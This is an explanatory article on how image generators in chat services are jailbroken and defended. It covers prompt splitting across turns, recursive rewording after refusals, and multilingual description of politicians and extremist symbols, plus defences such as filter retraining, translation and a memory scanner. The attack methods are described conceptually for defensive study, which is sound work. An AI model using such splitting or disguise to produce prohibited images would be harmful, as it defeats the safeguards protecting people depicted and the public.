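# Defending image generators against adaptive jailbreaks: targeted filter updates and whether they hold against new attacks

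## How image generators filter requests, and why split or rewritten requests pass

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the well-known ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, to produce a picture. Companies now build these models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, where a user can ask for a picture and then ask for changes. They also forbid certain pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one such product, lists sexual content, hate, gore, extremism and self-harm among the categories tested, and the product should refuse such requests or withhold the result.

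A jailbreak is a request that gets a prohibited picture out of a service despite its safeguards. Developers usually respond to a known jailbreak with a targeted update, which changes a filter to stop that one attack. Whether the update has a lasting benefit depends on what the filters can check and what an attacker can still do afterward.

### From request to picture

The standard safeguard has two parts: a prompt filter that checks the user's text before the model generates an image, and an image filter that checks the result before the user sees it. *InGuard* (2026), which proposes safeguards inside the model instead, calls this pair the conventional "outer guardrail". *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for such filters by Jin, Weng and colleagues, formalizes the arrangement. The prompt filter outputs 1 for safe or 0 for harmful, and the image model runs only if the output is 1. The image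 filter then rates the image in the same way, and the user receives it only if that output is also 1.

Chat adds one more component. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied services that keep the conversation from turn to turn, and they put the path of a request into one line:

I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

It reads from the inside out.

- Q is the sequence of the user's messages, q₁ to qᵣ, where r is the current turn. It grows as the conversation goes on.
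- F_in is the prompt filter.
- Mem is the memory, which combines the messages that passed into a single input for the model.
- M is the image model.
- F_out is the image filter.
- I is the image that comes out at the end, if one does.

A user who has asked for a harbour and then added a fishing boat might next type "make it evening". The prompt filter checks those three words and allows them. The memory combines them with the earlier requests, the model draws the scene at dusk, the image filter allows the picture, and the user sees it. In the test system that Zhao and colleagues built to imitate commercial services, the software then stores the new message for the next turn. If the prompt filter blocks a message, the user immediately gets a failure notice. If the image filter blocks the picture, the user also gets a failure notice, and the system drops the message from memory.

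In the test system, the prompt filter checks each message separately as it arrives, but the image model receives all the messages combined. The formula hides this problem, which is the main one, because F_in(Q) implies that the filter reads the whole sequence. A closer version would be Mem(F_in(q₁), F_in(q₂), …, F_in(qᵣ)).

Commercial services have more layers than this, in much the same order. In OpenAI's description, a language model checks a request before it reaches the image system. A "safety reasoning model" then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished picture. The layers only partly overlap. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the prompt layer caught 60 of 685 prohibited images that the image layer had missed.

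### How a service stores the conversation

Without some kind of memory, a generator told to "make it evening" would draw an evening scene without the harbour. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* advertises the ability to build on text and images already in the chat. Zhao and colleagues group the methods for doing this into three types.

The simplest method is to keep the full history. The service stores every message, labels who wrote it, and combines them all into one prompt for each new picture. *Short-term memory*, a guide from LangChain, which makes software for building chat applications, warns that a long history may exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and that most models do worse on long inputs even when they fit. Developers therefore often delete old messages, which removes the information in them. In LangChain's demonstration, a chatbot that could give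 the user's name can no longer do so after the program deletes the opening messages.

A summary avoids some of that loss. After each exchange, a language model summarizes the conversation so far, and the image model works from that summary. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's older image model DALL·E 3 worked this way. The summary can still leave out fine details.

With retrieval, the service turns each past message into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and fetches only the messages closest in meaning to the current one. LangChain has offered a ready-made component for this but now marks it as deprecated, so it is hard to say how common the approach still is.

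For a defender, the main difference between these memory methods is whether the combined request ever exists as readable text. A full history or a summary contains the request as text just before the image model runs, so a filter placed at that point could read it. With retrieval, the combined request may never exist as text, because the memory can pass the model a vector, which a text filter can't read. If the history is trimmed, the filter may be missing the early messages that give the later ones their meaning.

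The problem now reaches developers' products as well as the chat window. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran five Gemini and GPT Image models through the programming interfaces that companies sell to developers, with the earlier turns carried along. Zhao and colleagues' statement that only chat products have such memories, and that programming interfaces treat each request in isolation, is therefore out of date.

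### Why the combination passes

If a prompt filter scores each message for harmfulness and blocks only those above a threshold, a harmful request can pass when it is split into messages that each score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to stop these messages would also block many innocent users, because each part of a well-divided request is an ordinary message on its own. The information that would justify a refusal is in how the messages relate to each other, and a filter that scores them one at a time misses it.

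Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a Nazi picture book from 1936. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each picture alone shows a fairly ordinary scene, but the two in order make an antisemitic accusation, which an inspector who checks each picture separately would miss.

They then measured whether current generators would produce such series. They wrote 55 hateful stories as sequences of two to five ordinary-looking requests, in two languages and three visual styles, and ran each version three times on each of the five models. Of the 4,950 sessions, 4,717 yielded a full set of images. Human annotators judged whether each full set conveyed the hateful story. More than 80% did for every model, and 99.0% did for GPT Image 2. These percentages exclude unfinished sessions, so they overstate the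 attack's success rate, but only slightly for the five models together, because about 95% of sessions finished.

When a divided request produces a single picture, the image filter can check the complete object and may catch what the prompt filter could not. These stories instead spread their meaning over several images, each harmless on its own, so the image filter, like the prompt filter, is unlikely to catch them.

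Research on chat models that take in images and answer in text supports the same conclusion, but only by analogy, because these models don't generate images. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 such models and found that attacks succeed more often as a harmful dialogue gets longer. *LLaVAShield* (2025) argues that risk accumulates over a conversation and that moderating single turns is poorly suited to it.

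Prompt splitting deliberately exploits this gap. An attacker spreads a prohibited request over several parts or turns that each look harmless, then relies on the service's memory to recombine them.

In recursive rewriting, the attacker rewords or subdivides the parts of a request that the filter still blocks, then resubmits them until every part passes or the attempts run out. Zhao and colleagues combined splitting and recursive rewriting in one automated attack.

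Recursive rewriting depends on refusals. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the filters, the memory or the model, and sees only a notice that generation has failed. That notice still provides a little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, or about a thousand with ten answers. A delivered picture provides more than one bit, since the attacker can judge how close it came to what they wanted.

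A service can hide some of how its filters work by keeping its notices vague. In the test system, the user gets a failure notice whether the prompt filter or the image filter blocked the request. The user can still tell that the request was refused, because no image arrives.

### Counting successes and mistakes

The basic measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests for which the attacker obtains the prohibited image. An image counts only if the service delivered it and its content is in fact prohibited.

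Both conditions are necessary because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, attacks fail in two opposite ways. A filter catches a request that is disguised too lightly, while one disguised too heavily passes every filter but leads the model to draw something harmless. Counting only what got past the filters would score that harmless picture as a success, and counting only what the model drew would include pictures that the image filter blocked.

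OpenAI's figures for the main model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 show the size of the error. On a set of prompts written to provoke violations, 77.0% led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a prohibited image that would have reached the user. The true attack success rate on this test is therefore 1.09%. Counting every delivered image as a success would give about 78%, assuming that the safe ones all arrived, and counting every unsafe outcome, blocked or not, would give about 23%.

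Researchers define a successful attack in different ways. Jin and colleagues also require the picture to match the original request. This fits the attacker's aim of getting a particular picture, but for the service, any prohibited picture that gets out is a failure. *DiSCO* (2026), an image defence, uses the fraction of tested prompts whose images are judged unsafe. Researchers also have to decide which images are unsafe. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to do this and compared its judgments with those of people.

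Even a test set of "prohibited requests" can contain mislabeled prompts. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a prompt collection that many papers use for testing, 36.3% of the prompts turned out to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for a ranking unless the papers use the same prompts, judge and definition of success.

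A low attack success rate also means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests or images that a filter blocks. A service that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *InGuard* reports a similar measure, the "benign disturbance rate". Lowering one of the two rates usually raises the other. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o, used as a prompt filter, caught 90.8% of harmful prompts but blocked 54.8% of harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 43.8% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 0.14% of the harmless ones. Neither filter is good enough to use alone, and both belong to an older generation of models.

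Whole products show the same tradeoff between blocking violations and allowing permitted requests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters raised the share of tests without a policy violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of permitted requests that the system complied with fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

The query budget is the number of tries an attacker is allowed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 63% for a hundred tries. Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when the attacker resends refused words to a filter that always answers the same way, and underestimates it when the attacker learns from each refusal. Zhao and colleagues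 cap the number of queries and report the average that their attack needs, even though, as they note, chat services often sell unlimited use by subscription. Leng and colleagues resubmitted a refused request only once. Without the query budget, readers can't tell from an attack success rate how many tries the attacker needed.

### What a fix can generalise to

When an attack becomes known, a service can update its prompt filter using recorded examples of it. The update will stop those examples, and it can also generalise in three directions, which people often fail to distinguish.

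An updated filter may stop new prompts from the same attack, which disguise other prohibited requests in the same way. It may stop a new family of attacks that work on a different principle. Or it may stop an adaptive attack, which somebody tunes or redesigns to get past the updated filter.

In a paper, "unseen" can mean any of these. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models, measured protection against new prompts from a known attack separately from protection against unseen variants of that attack, which was generally weaker. The variants are a step towards real adaptation, but the researchers fixed them in advance, and each was related to an attack the defence had already encountered. *DiSCO* tests on two fixed collections of unsafe prompts that it calls unseen. *PromptSafe* (2025), another image defence, distinguishes these cases more clearly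 by reporting separate results for types of harm left out of training, for adaptive attacks and for jailbreaks.

A filter's success against new prompts from the same attack is weak evidence that it will stop adaptive attacks. A static test replays attack prompts made before the defence existed and reports their average success rate. If the developers fitted the update to prompts from the same source, a low average shows that the filter has learned to recognise prompts from that source. An adaptive attacker can use other prompts, chosen after the update with refusals as a guide, and needs only one that works for any given picture. The old prompts are also still available, so the best adaptive attack succeeds at least as often as the replayed one. The static result is therefore a lower bound on the attacker's real success rate, and the test doesn't measure how much higher the real rate is.

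Recursive rewriting changes a request each time the filter refuses it, so replaying old conversations is a poor test of an updated filter. If this month's filter blocks all of last month's conversations, the test shows only that it blocks wordings the attack would have abandoned at the first refusal. The update may still have helped. For example, the attacker might now need four times as many tries, which could be enough to exhaust a realistic budget. Only a test that lets the attack continue and counts its queries would show this.

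Researchers have measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises much of the academic work on defences for relying on attacks that don't adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of test. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let few of them through, but up to 50.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could watch the results and revise. Those systems were language-model agents, and the size of the gap may well differ for image generators. For both, a success rate measured on fixed attacks can understate what an adaptive attacker would achieve. This includes the 1.09% for ChatGPT Images 2.5,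 since OpenAI states that its findings hold for a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

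## Updating the prompt filter after a known attack

A service that learns of a new attack usually has only a few of the prompts that got through. Its developers must use these to change the prompt filter so that it stops the rest of the attack without blocking ordinary requests. How many other prompts the change affects depends on how well the developers prepare the examples and what kind of change they make. With the same ten prompts, they might add ten phrases to a list of banned words, or they might retrain the filter and shift its scores for thousands of requests that nobody has sent yet.

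### The steps of an update

Developers first collect prompts that got past the prompt filter. That filter's records are little help because it rated all of these prompts safe. The image filter's records are more useful, since every image it blocks came from a prompt that the prompt filter allowed. Users and outside researchers report others. Prompts that beat both filters and go unreported are missing from the collection, so it over-represents attacks the service could already partly detect. The *Rapid Response* experiment by Peng and colleagues follows most of this procedure on text models. They assume that a company can identify successful attacks afterwards, through a review too slow to run before the user sees the answer. To learn of attacks sooner, they suggest measures such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

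Annotators then label each prompt as harmful or harmless. When a harmful request is split across several messages, they must label the combined request, which is possible only if the earlier messages were kept. If they label only the last message, such as "make it evening", the filter learns to block people who want an evening scene. Borderline content is also difficult to label. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a prompt filter from Meta, lists low agreement between annotators among the main obstacles to automated moderation.

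A handful of examples is too few to train on, so the developers generate variants. Peng and colleagues gave a language model one observed attack and a different prohibited request, and had it write a new prompt in the attack's style. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. Many of the results were unsuitable. One variant, meant to be a dangerous request, was instead a question about how to build an emergency warning signal for a neighbourhood out of household items. A filter trained on that example as an attack would learn to block a harmless question, so it's worth having someone read a sample of the variants before training.

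The developers then update the filter by retraining it, adding entries to a list, or, if the filter is a general language model, rewriting its instructions. To retrain the filter in their experiment, Peng and colleagues combined the 5,000 to 6,000 attack examples with an equal number of ordinary requests, so that the filter couldn't succeed by blocking everything.

Retraining also changes the scores that the filter gives to every prompt, so the old threshold no longer produces the same refusal rate. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of ordinary requests as before the update, which makes the comparison with the old filter fair. However, they chose the new threshold on the training data, and a filter tends to perform better on that data than on fresh requests.

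Before release, the developers run the filter on legitimate prompts, and they need a large sample to detect a rise in false positives. If the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, a test on 1,000 legitimate prompts will show about ten blocked requests instead of five, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 20,000 prompts, the count rises from about 100 to about 200, a much clearer difference. The sample also needs prompts that resemble the attack, because unrelated ones, such as requests for pictures of cats, would reveal very little about the update's effects. After an attack that used political figures, the sample would include prompts for history lessons, news illustrations and campaign posters.

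Deployment, the last step, should be quick because text filters are predictable. *SneakyPrompt* (2023), an early study of automated attacks on image generators, found that a prompt that had passed a text filter once on the open model Stable Diffusion passed every time it was reused. Reuse worked only about 70% of the time against image filters, because the model generates a different image on each run and the filter catches some of them. Anyone with a working prompt can therefore keep using it until the service updates its prompt filter. According to Chen and colleagues, retraining typically takes several days to weeks.

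### Longer blocklists

The fastest way to update a prompt filter is to add words to its list. The filter matches only the words on that list, so it will stop a copied prompt but miss a reworded one. In the *SneakyPrompt* tests, the automated attack got past a word-matching filter for every prompt, after 2.26 tries on average. A trained text classifier did somewhat better, as the attack got past it for 79% of the prompts and needed about 20 tries.

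A regular expression can match more than single words, such as any sentence in which one phrase follows another. Peng and colleagues had a language model write one for each known attack and each generated variant. If an expression missed its target or matched a known legitimate prompt, the model got that feedback and tried again, up to five times. After a single example of each type of attack, these expressions cut the success of new prompts from the same attacks more than fifteenfold. They did much worse on unseen variants, plausibly because each expression matched a recurring phrase that the variants didn't contain.

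A list can also hold concepts. *Latent Guard* (2024) describes a filter that turns each banned concept into a vector, turns the prompt into a vector for comparison with that concept, and measures the distance D between the two. It rates the prompt safe only if

D(h_c, h_p,c) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list,

where h_c is the vector for the concept, h_p,c is the vector for the prompt when compared with that concept, and γ is the threshold. Since the filter compares meanings, one entry can cover many wordings, and a developer who learns of a new kind of harm can extend the list with a short description of it.

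Someone still has to identify the right concept from the examples, and some prohibited pictures can't be captured by a single concept. For example, a service may want to prevent fabricated pictures of a politician proudly holding an extremist flag. An entry for either the politician or the flag would block many innocent requests, since politicians are legitimate subjects and a history lesson may need a picture of the flag. An entry for the combination would work, as long as the prompt expresses the combination clearly enough to be close to that entry.

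### Training on attack prompts

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attack prompts to the filter's training data, so the filter can learn features that no developer thought to write down. *SneakyPrompt* listed this as a possible defence in 2023, but cautioned that an attacker may still find new prompts that pass the retrained filter and keep their meaning. This caution was based on an analogy with image recognition, where researchers had spent years training classifiers on manipulated pictures and new manipulations still succeeded. The study didn't measure how much protection such training would give a prompt filter.

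Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating a defence against jailbreaks of language models, using six types of attack, three models and an existing prompt filter, Llama Guard 2. Retraining the filter worked best. After retraining on one observed example of each attack type plus generated variants, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts from the same attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants.

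Out of every 1,000 attacks that used to work, about 4 still would in the first test and about 64 in the second, sixteen times as many. Still, cutting successful attacks by more than nine tenths using one example per attack is a very good result, and better than the 2023 caution might have suggested.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on the observed examples alone, attack success averaged 12% over both tests. With the full set of variants, it averaged about 1.3%. The number of variants mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them, so a defender can cheaply generate more variants with an ordinary model.

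The filter may perform less well in practice. Peng and colleagues measured false refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations with inappropriate requests already removed. They also took the ordinary requests for training from WildChat, and acknowledge that the filter may partly have adapted to that collection. The test contains few borderline requests, so a filter can do well on it and still refuse many of them. Peng and colleagues also point out that updating a filter after an attack suits harms that are individually small, but comes too late when a single output can do serious damage. For an image service, a faked picture of a head of state during a war might do that much damage, while one more gory picture probably wouldn't.

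Both the attacks and the filter were for text models. Prompts for image generators are shorter and more descriptive, and often differ from a legitimate prompt by only a word or two. The nearest evidence for image prompts comes from *Class-RAG*. Chen and colleagues gave their filter a library of labelled prompts, from which it retrieves the two harmful and two harmless examples most similar to each request. A language model they trained to use such comparisons then estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. Developers update the filter by adding examples to the library, which is faster than retraining and takes effect within minutes to hours.

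Chen and colleagues tested this with prompts from collections that the filter hadn't been trained on. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how reliably the filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. On the I2P++ collection, the filter scored 0.229 with its original library and 0.791 after they added outside examples. For versions of the same prompts with altered spelling or spacing, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.677.

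This is a large improvement, but the new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the result applies only to more prompts from a known source. The harmful prompts come from I2P, where Jin and colleagues found some prompts mislabelled. The harmless ones are captions of everyday photographs, so a filter could tell many of them apart from the harmful prompts by style alone.

Like every method that learns from attack prompts, the library helps only when a new request resembles a stored one. If an attacker disguises a request so that it falls near the harmless examples, the library won't stop it and might even help the attacker, since the filter will then read two harmless examples that closely resemble the request.

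### Converting prompts to a standard form

Another approach is to remove the disguise from a prompt before running the existing filter. The service can correct odd spellings, replace unusual characters with ordinary ones, and translate everything into one language. *SneakyPrompt* proposes a very simple version, which rejects words that appear in no dictionary. This would have stopped many of the prompts in the study, but the paper notes that a later attack could use only real words.

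Developers can use examples of an attack to design a conversion step without retraining the filter. If the attack relies on strange spelling, they can add a step that corrects spelling before the prompt reaches the filter. This works for every prohibited subject, including those absent from the examples, whereas a retrained filter would need training examples covering enough subjects to learn the general rule. But a conversion step undoes only the kind of disguise it was designed for, and it adds no knowledge of what is prohibited.

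The main test of this approach on image generators is in *PC2* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a study of fabricated political pictures for the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The researchers wrote 240 requests in English involving 36 public figures. Of the requests, 121 were for pictures of a real politician with a charged object or gesture, such as an extremist flag, and 119 were for pictures of a politician with a written political slogan. The web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the same OpenAI image model, refused all 240.

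Choi and colleagues then disguised the requests by replacing names and symbols with descriptions in several languages within one prompt. According to them, this worked because a filter judges political sensitivity from how the parts of a request relate to each other, and fails to connect the parts when they are in different languages. In an earlier trial, they had described a figure in detail in English only, and the service identified the figure and refused the request.

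The filter's poor understanding of some languages doesn't explain the results very well. Languages that GPT-4o translates almost perfectly also appeared regularly in successful prompts, and some that it translates badly never appeared. Training the filter on more text in rare languages would therefore probably not have been enough.

Five human annotators judged the pictures. A picture counted as a success only if the service had delivered it, the political meaning was intact, and the intended person was recognisable. The annotators first judged 20 practice images without any rules, discussed their disagreements, and wrote guidelines. On another 20 images, their agreement reached 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choi and colleagues then divided the main set evenly among the five, so each image seems to have had only one judge. Because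 agreement was so high, this shouldn't have changed the totals much.

The defence translates a mixed prompt into one "relevant" language before the filter checks it. Since that language isn't known in advance, the defence first splits the prompt into its single-language pieces and uses a language model to infer which country each piece concerns.

| Service | Attack success without translation | With translation | Successes out of 240 |
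|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.25% | 18.33% | 207, then 44 |
| GPT-5 | 68.33% | 14.17% | 164, then 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.25% | 18.33% | 183, then 44 |

The translation removed between 76% and 79% of the successes on each service. With 240 prompts, the difference between the remaining success rates of 14% and 18% is too small to mean much. The shares removed were similar even though the three services had rather different starting points, which suggests that the translation was undoing the same part of the attack each time.

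Choi and colleagues explain the remaining cases by saying that translation aligns the language of a prompt but not its vocabulary. For example, if somebody writes "the playwright from Stratford" in Welsh, a translator will return the same phrase in English, and a filter that searches for Shakespeare's name will still not find it. The attack had changed the language and also described the person and the symbol instead of naming them, and translation reversed only the change of language. The filter could often identify the person and the symbol from the English descriptions, which is presumably why translation helped as much as it did, but it could not do so in the remaining cases.

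A developer could then add a step that replaces descriptions of people with their names. This is possible in principle, since the image system drew the right person from the description. But the step would sometimes mistake a legitimate request, such as "an elderly man in a blue suit", for a description of a president.

A filter based on a concept list would probably have had difficulty detecting the same prompts. When Choi and colleagues plotted the requests by meaning, the disguised versions were far from the originals, outside the region that a filter such as *Latent Guard* would check. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so it is only rough evidence of distance.

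Choi and colleagues report attack success for the translation step but no false positive rate, so the experiment doesn't show how the defence affects harmless requests. Many people mix languages in one message for ordinary reasons, such as asking in Korean for a poster with an English slogan. Every such request would pass through a step that relies on guesses about countries and politics, and any wrong guess would change the text the filter checks.

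Translating disguised prompts also helps only to the extent that the filter blocks the same requests in plain English. Choi and colleagues sent the same 240 requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro in plain English, and it produced images for 76.67% of them. These tests date from November 2025. The products have since changed, and OpenAI has replaced the image model, so the percentages don't describe the current services, although the reason for the remaining failures doesn't depend on a particular model.

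Choi and colleagues ran the defence against prompts from the original attack, apparently without retuning it. A check on the finished picture lowered the GPT-4o figure further, to 11.67%.

### Rewriting every prompt

A service can also have a language model rewrite every request in plain, neutral words before the image model sees it. The image model then draws from the rewritten request, whereas translating requests into a standard form only for the filter means the image model can still work from the user's own words.

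Because the rewriter works with meaning, it may catch disguises that contain no odd spelling or mixed languages. For example, it might replace "the playwright from Stratford" with "Shakespeare". It can also soften a request, such as by making a violent scene merely tense, so that even a hostile prompt produces a harmless image. Developers can update it quickly by adding the new attack and a few examples to its instructions. But if the filter checks the text only before rewriting, the rewriter could clarify an obscure request without detecting the harm and give the image model a better description of the prohibited picture than the attacker wrote. A check after rewriting would examine the clearer version.

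The rewriter can't learn from attack examples what a legitimate user wanted. A cautious rewriter would tone down parts of a war photographer's memoir, an anatomy plate or a love scene, which would spoil the picture. But if its instructions tell it to leave artistic and educational requests alone, attackers have a good reason to write their prompts that way. Attack examples don't settle where to draw the line because they include no legitimate requests.

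There is some evidence that rewriting prompts can distort legitimate requests. *OVERT* (2025) collects legitimate prompts that image generators tend to refuse wrongly, and tests whether having Gemini 2.0 Flash reword them reduces refusals. Refusals fell somewhat, but the reworded prompts often lost their original intent, and Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro still refused more than 40% of them. The experiment used only legitimate prompts, so it does not measure how many attacks a rewriter would stop. It shows that a capable language model had trouble making a prompt look safer while keeping its meaning, even when working in the user's interests, and a rewriter told to be suspicious is unlikely to do better.

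Mandatory rewriting is also not entirely new. Choi and colleagues say commercial image services commonly use a language model to revise or soften risky prompts. If the GPT services had such a layer in November 2025, the attack achieved success rates of 68% to 86% despite it. Outsiders can't tell how strict any such layer was, so these results cast more doubt on rewriting as a complete defense than on whether it helps at all.

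### What a stricter filter costs

Each of these updates can raise the false positive rate, and even a small rise affects many people because nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 9,990,000 are legitimate. An update raises the share of malicious requests that the filter detects from 60% to 80%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. Each day, the filter then catches 2,000 more malicious requests and wrongly flags 49,950 more legitimate ones.

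| Requests per day | Before the update | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, stopped | 6,000 | 8,000 | +2,000 |
| Legitimate, blocked | 49,950 | 99,900 | +49,950 |

After the update, the service blocks about 25 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. The malicious share of blocked requests falls from roughly 11% to about 7%, so a person who reviews them will find fewer real attacks per hour, even though the filter catches more.

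An attacker whose request is blocked can also try again, so 2,000 stopped requests don't amount to 2,000 stopped attackers. If each try gets past the filter independently, with a chance of 40% before the update and 20% after it, an attacker needs five tries on average instead of two and a half. With ten tries, the chance of getting past the filter at least once falls from 99.4% to 89.3%. As a rough guide, the update hinders a persistent attacker much less than the rise in the block rate from 60% to 80% suggests. Legitimate users whose requests are blocked are usually less persistent, and many will conclude that the service can't draw what they asked for.

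Whether stopping one request justifies 25 extra refusals depends on the harm. That many would be easy to justify for pictures that sexualise children but hard to justify for mild gore.

The ratio also depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. If they made up 1% of the traffic, the same update would stop 20,000 more of them and block 49,500 more legitimate requests, or about two and a half legitimate requests for each malicious one stopped. A service can therefore use the stricter filter only where attacks are concentrated, for example on accounts with several recent refusals. After an attack like the one Choi and colleagues studied, it could also use the filter on prompts that mix languages, but then the false positives would fall mostly on people who write in two languages.

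The developers could instead reset the threshold after retraining to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%, as Peng and colleagues did. Detection might then rise only to 70%, for example, which would stop 1,000 more malicious requests a day instead of 2,000, with no increase in blocked legitimate requests. Keeping the false positive rate fixed also distinguishes between two reasons detection can rise: the filter may have become better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or it may just be blocking more requests.

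The overall false positive rate can stay the same after an update even if the filter starts blocking different people. In *OVERT*'s category for illegal activities, two commercial generators refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful prompts paired with them. One refused prompt was for a video game scene about smuggling, while its harmful counterpart was accepted. Adding more harmful examples in an update could easily make this worse if the filter treats the subject itself as a sign of harm. To detect this, the developers would have to compare false positive rates by subject and by language before and after the update, with enough legitimate prompts in each group to reveal a difference.

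## Checking the whole conversation instead of each request

To catch split requests, a service can give the prompt filter more text to check instead of making the filter stricter. After the memory combines the user's messages, a check just before the image model can examine the resulting request.

### The memory scanner

Zhao and colleagues call this check a memory scanner. It sits between the memory and the image model, so the path of a request becomes

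I = F_out(M(F_mem(Mem(F_in(q₁), …, F_in(qᵣ)))))

where F_mem is the scanner and the other symbols mean what they did before. If the scanner rates the combined text unsafe, the service rejects the current request. Otherwise the text goes on to the image model. The existing filters stay in place, so in this design OpenAI's moderation models check each message as it arrives, then the combined conversation, then the finished picture.

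The scanner reads every stored message if the service keeps the full history, or just the summary if the service keeps a summary instead. A summary can lose details, but this is a limited problem because the image model works from the same summary and is unlikely to draw something that isn't in it.

With retrieval, the scanner reads the text of relevant earlier exchanges instead of the vector. This works only if the model's input came from those same exchanges, since otherwise the scanner checks a different request from the one the model draws.

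Rechecking the history at every turn takes extra computing time. In a conversation of ten messages with 20 words each, a filter that checks messages separately processes 200 words in total, while one that rechecks the whole conversation at every turn processes 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,100. Image prompts are short, so the extra time is small unless conversations get very long.

### The test system

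In a 2026 USENIX Security Symposium study, Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on VisionFlow, an image service they simulated because outsiders can't insert a scanner into a commercial one. They built VisionFlow from LangChain components, following the published design of DALL·E 3, and used the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate the images. They kept the model's random starting point fixed within each conversation so that changes in the image came mostly from changes in the prompt. The standard configuration stored the full conversation history and used OpenAI's text and image moderation models to filter prompts and images.

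The prohibited requests came from two existing collections. VBCDE has 100 prompts on violence, gore, illegal activities, discrimination and pornography. UnsafeDiff has 30, on harassment, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

GPT-4o classified each delivered picture as safe or unsafe. To test it, three of the researchers labelled a separate batch of pictures and kept only those on which all three agreed. GPT-4o flagged 93.7% of the unsafe pictures and none of the safe ones, so the attack's reported success rates are probably slightly too low. It would likely do worse on borderline pictures, which this test mostly excluded. But GPT-4o scored the attack both with and without the scanner, so its mistakes shouldn't distort the comparison much.

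The simulated service doesn't seem to have been unusually weak. When Zhao and colleagues sent prompts they had developed on it to the image tools in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, between 48.0% and 56.7% succeeded, a higher rate than on the simulation.

### How much the scanner helped

| Prompt set | Attack success without scanner | With scanner | Average queries without scanner | With scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
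| VBCDE, 100 prompts | 32.3% | 27.7% | 12.18 | 14.06 |
| UnsafeDiff, 30 prompts | 28.7% | 21.3% | 10.26 | 11.78 |

The scanner cut the attack's successes by about a seventh on the first set and a quarter on the second, and the attacker needed about 15% more queries on both. The query count changed, so the attack evidently ran against the scanner and responded to its refusals, which is a harder test than replaying old prompts. Zhao and colleagues call the scanner the most effective of their defences, although an extra check on the finished picture did slightly better on VBCDE.

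These reductions are small, and whether they exceed chance depends on the number of trials, which the paper doesn't state. There can't have been just one trial per prompt, because 32.3% of 100 VBCDE prompts and 28.7% of 30 UnsafeDiff prompts aren't whole numbers. All the success rates for both sets end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would with 300 trials per set, which would mean three runs of each VBCDE prompt and ten of each UnsafeDiff prompt. If so, successes fell from 97 to 83 on VBCDE and from 86 to 64 on UnsafeDiff.

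A standard test divides the difference between two success rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the scanner, p is their average, and n is the number of trials in each condition. For VBCDE, z is about 1.25. If the scanner had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear about 21% of the time. For UnsafeDiff, z is about 2.07 and this probability is 4%. Across both sets, successes fell from 183 to 147 out of 600, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled reduction is about 1 to 11 percentage points.

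This calculation treats all the trials as independent, but we learn less about other prompts from ten runs of one prompt than from single runs of ten different prompts. In the extreme case where every run of a prompt had the same result, UnsafeDiff would give only 30 independent results per condition, with roughly nine successes before and six after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The scanner probably helps a little against this attack, but it's unlikely to help a lot.

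### Why the combined text can still look harmless

When the filter blocks a word, the attack replaces it with a description of parts or visible features, then splits up that description too. The memory puts the pieces next to each other, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that it can't turn them back into the original concept.

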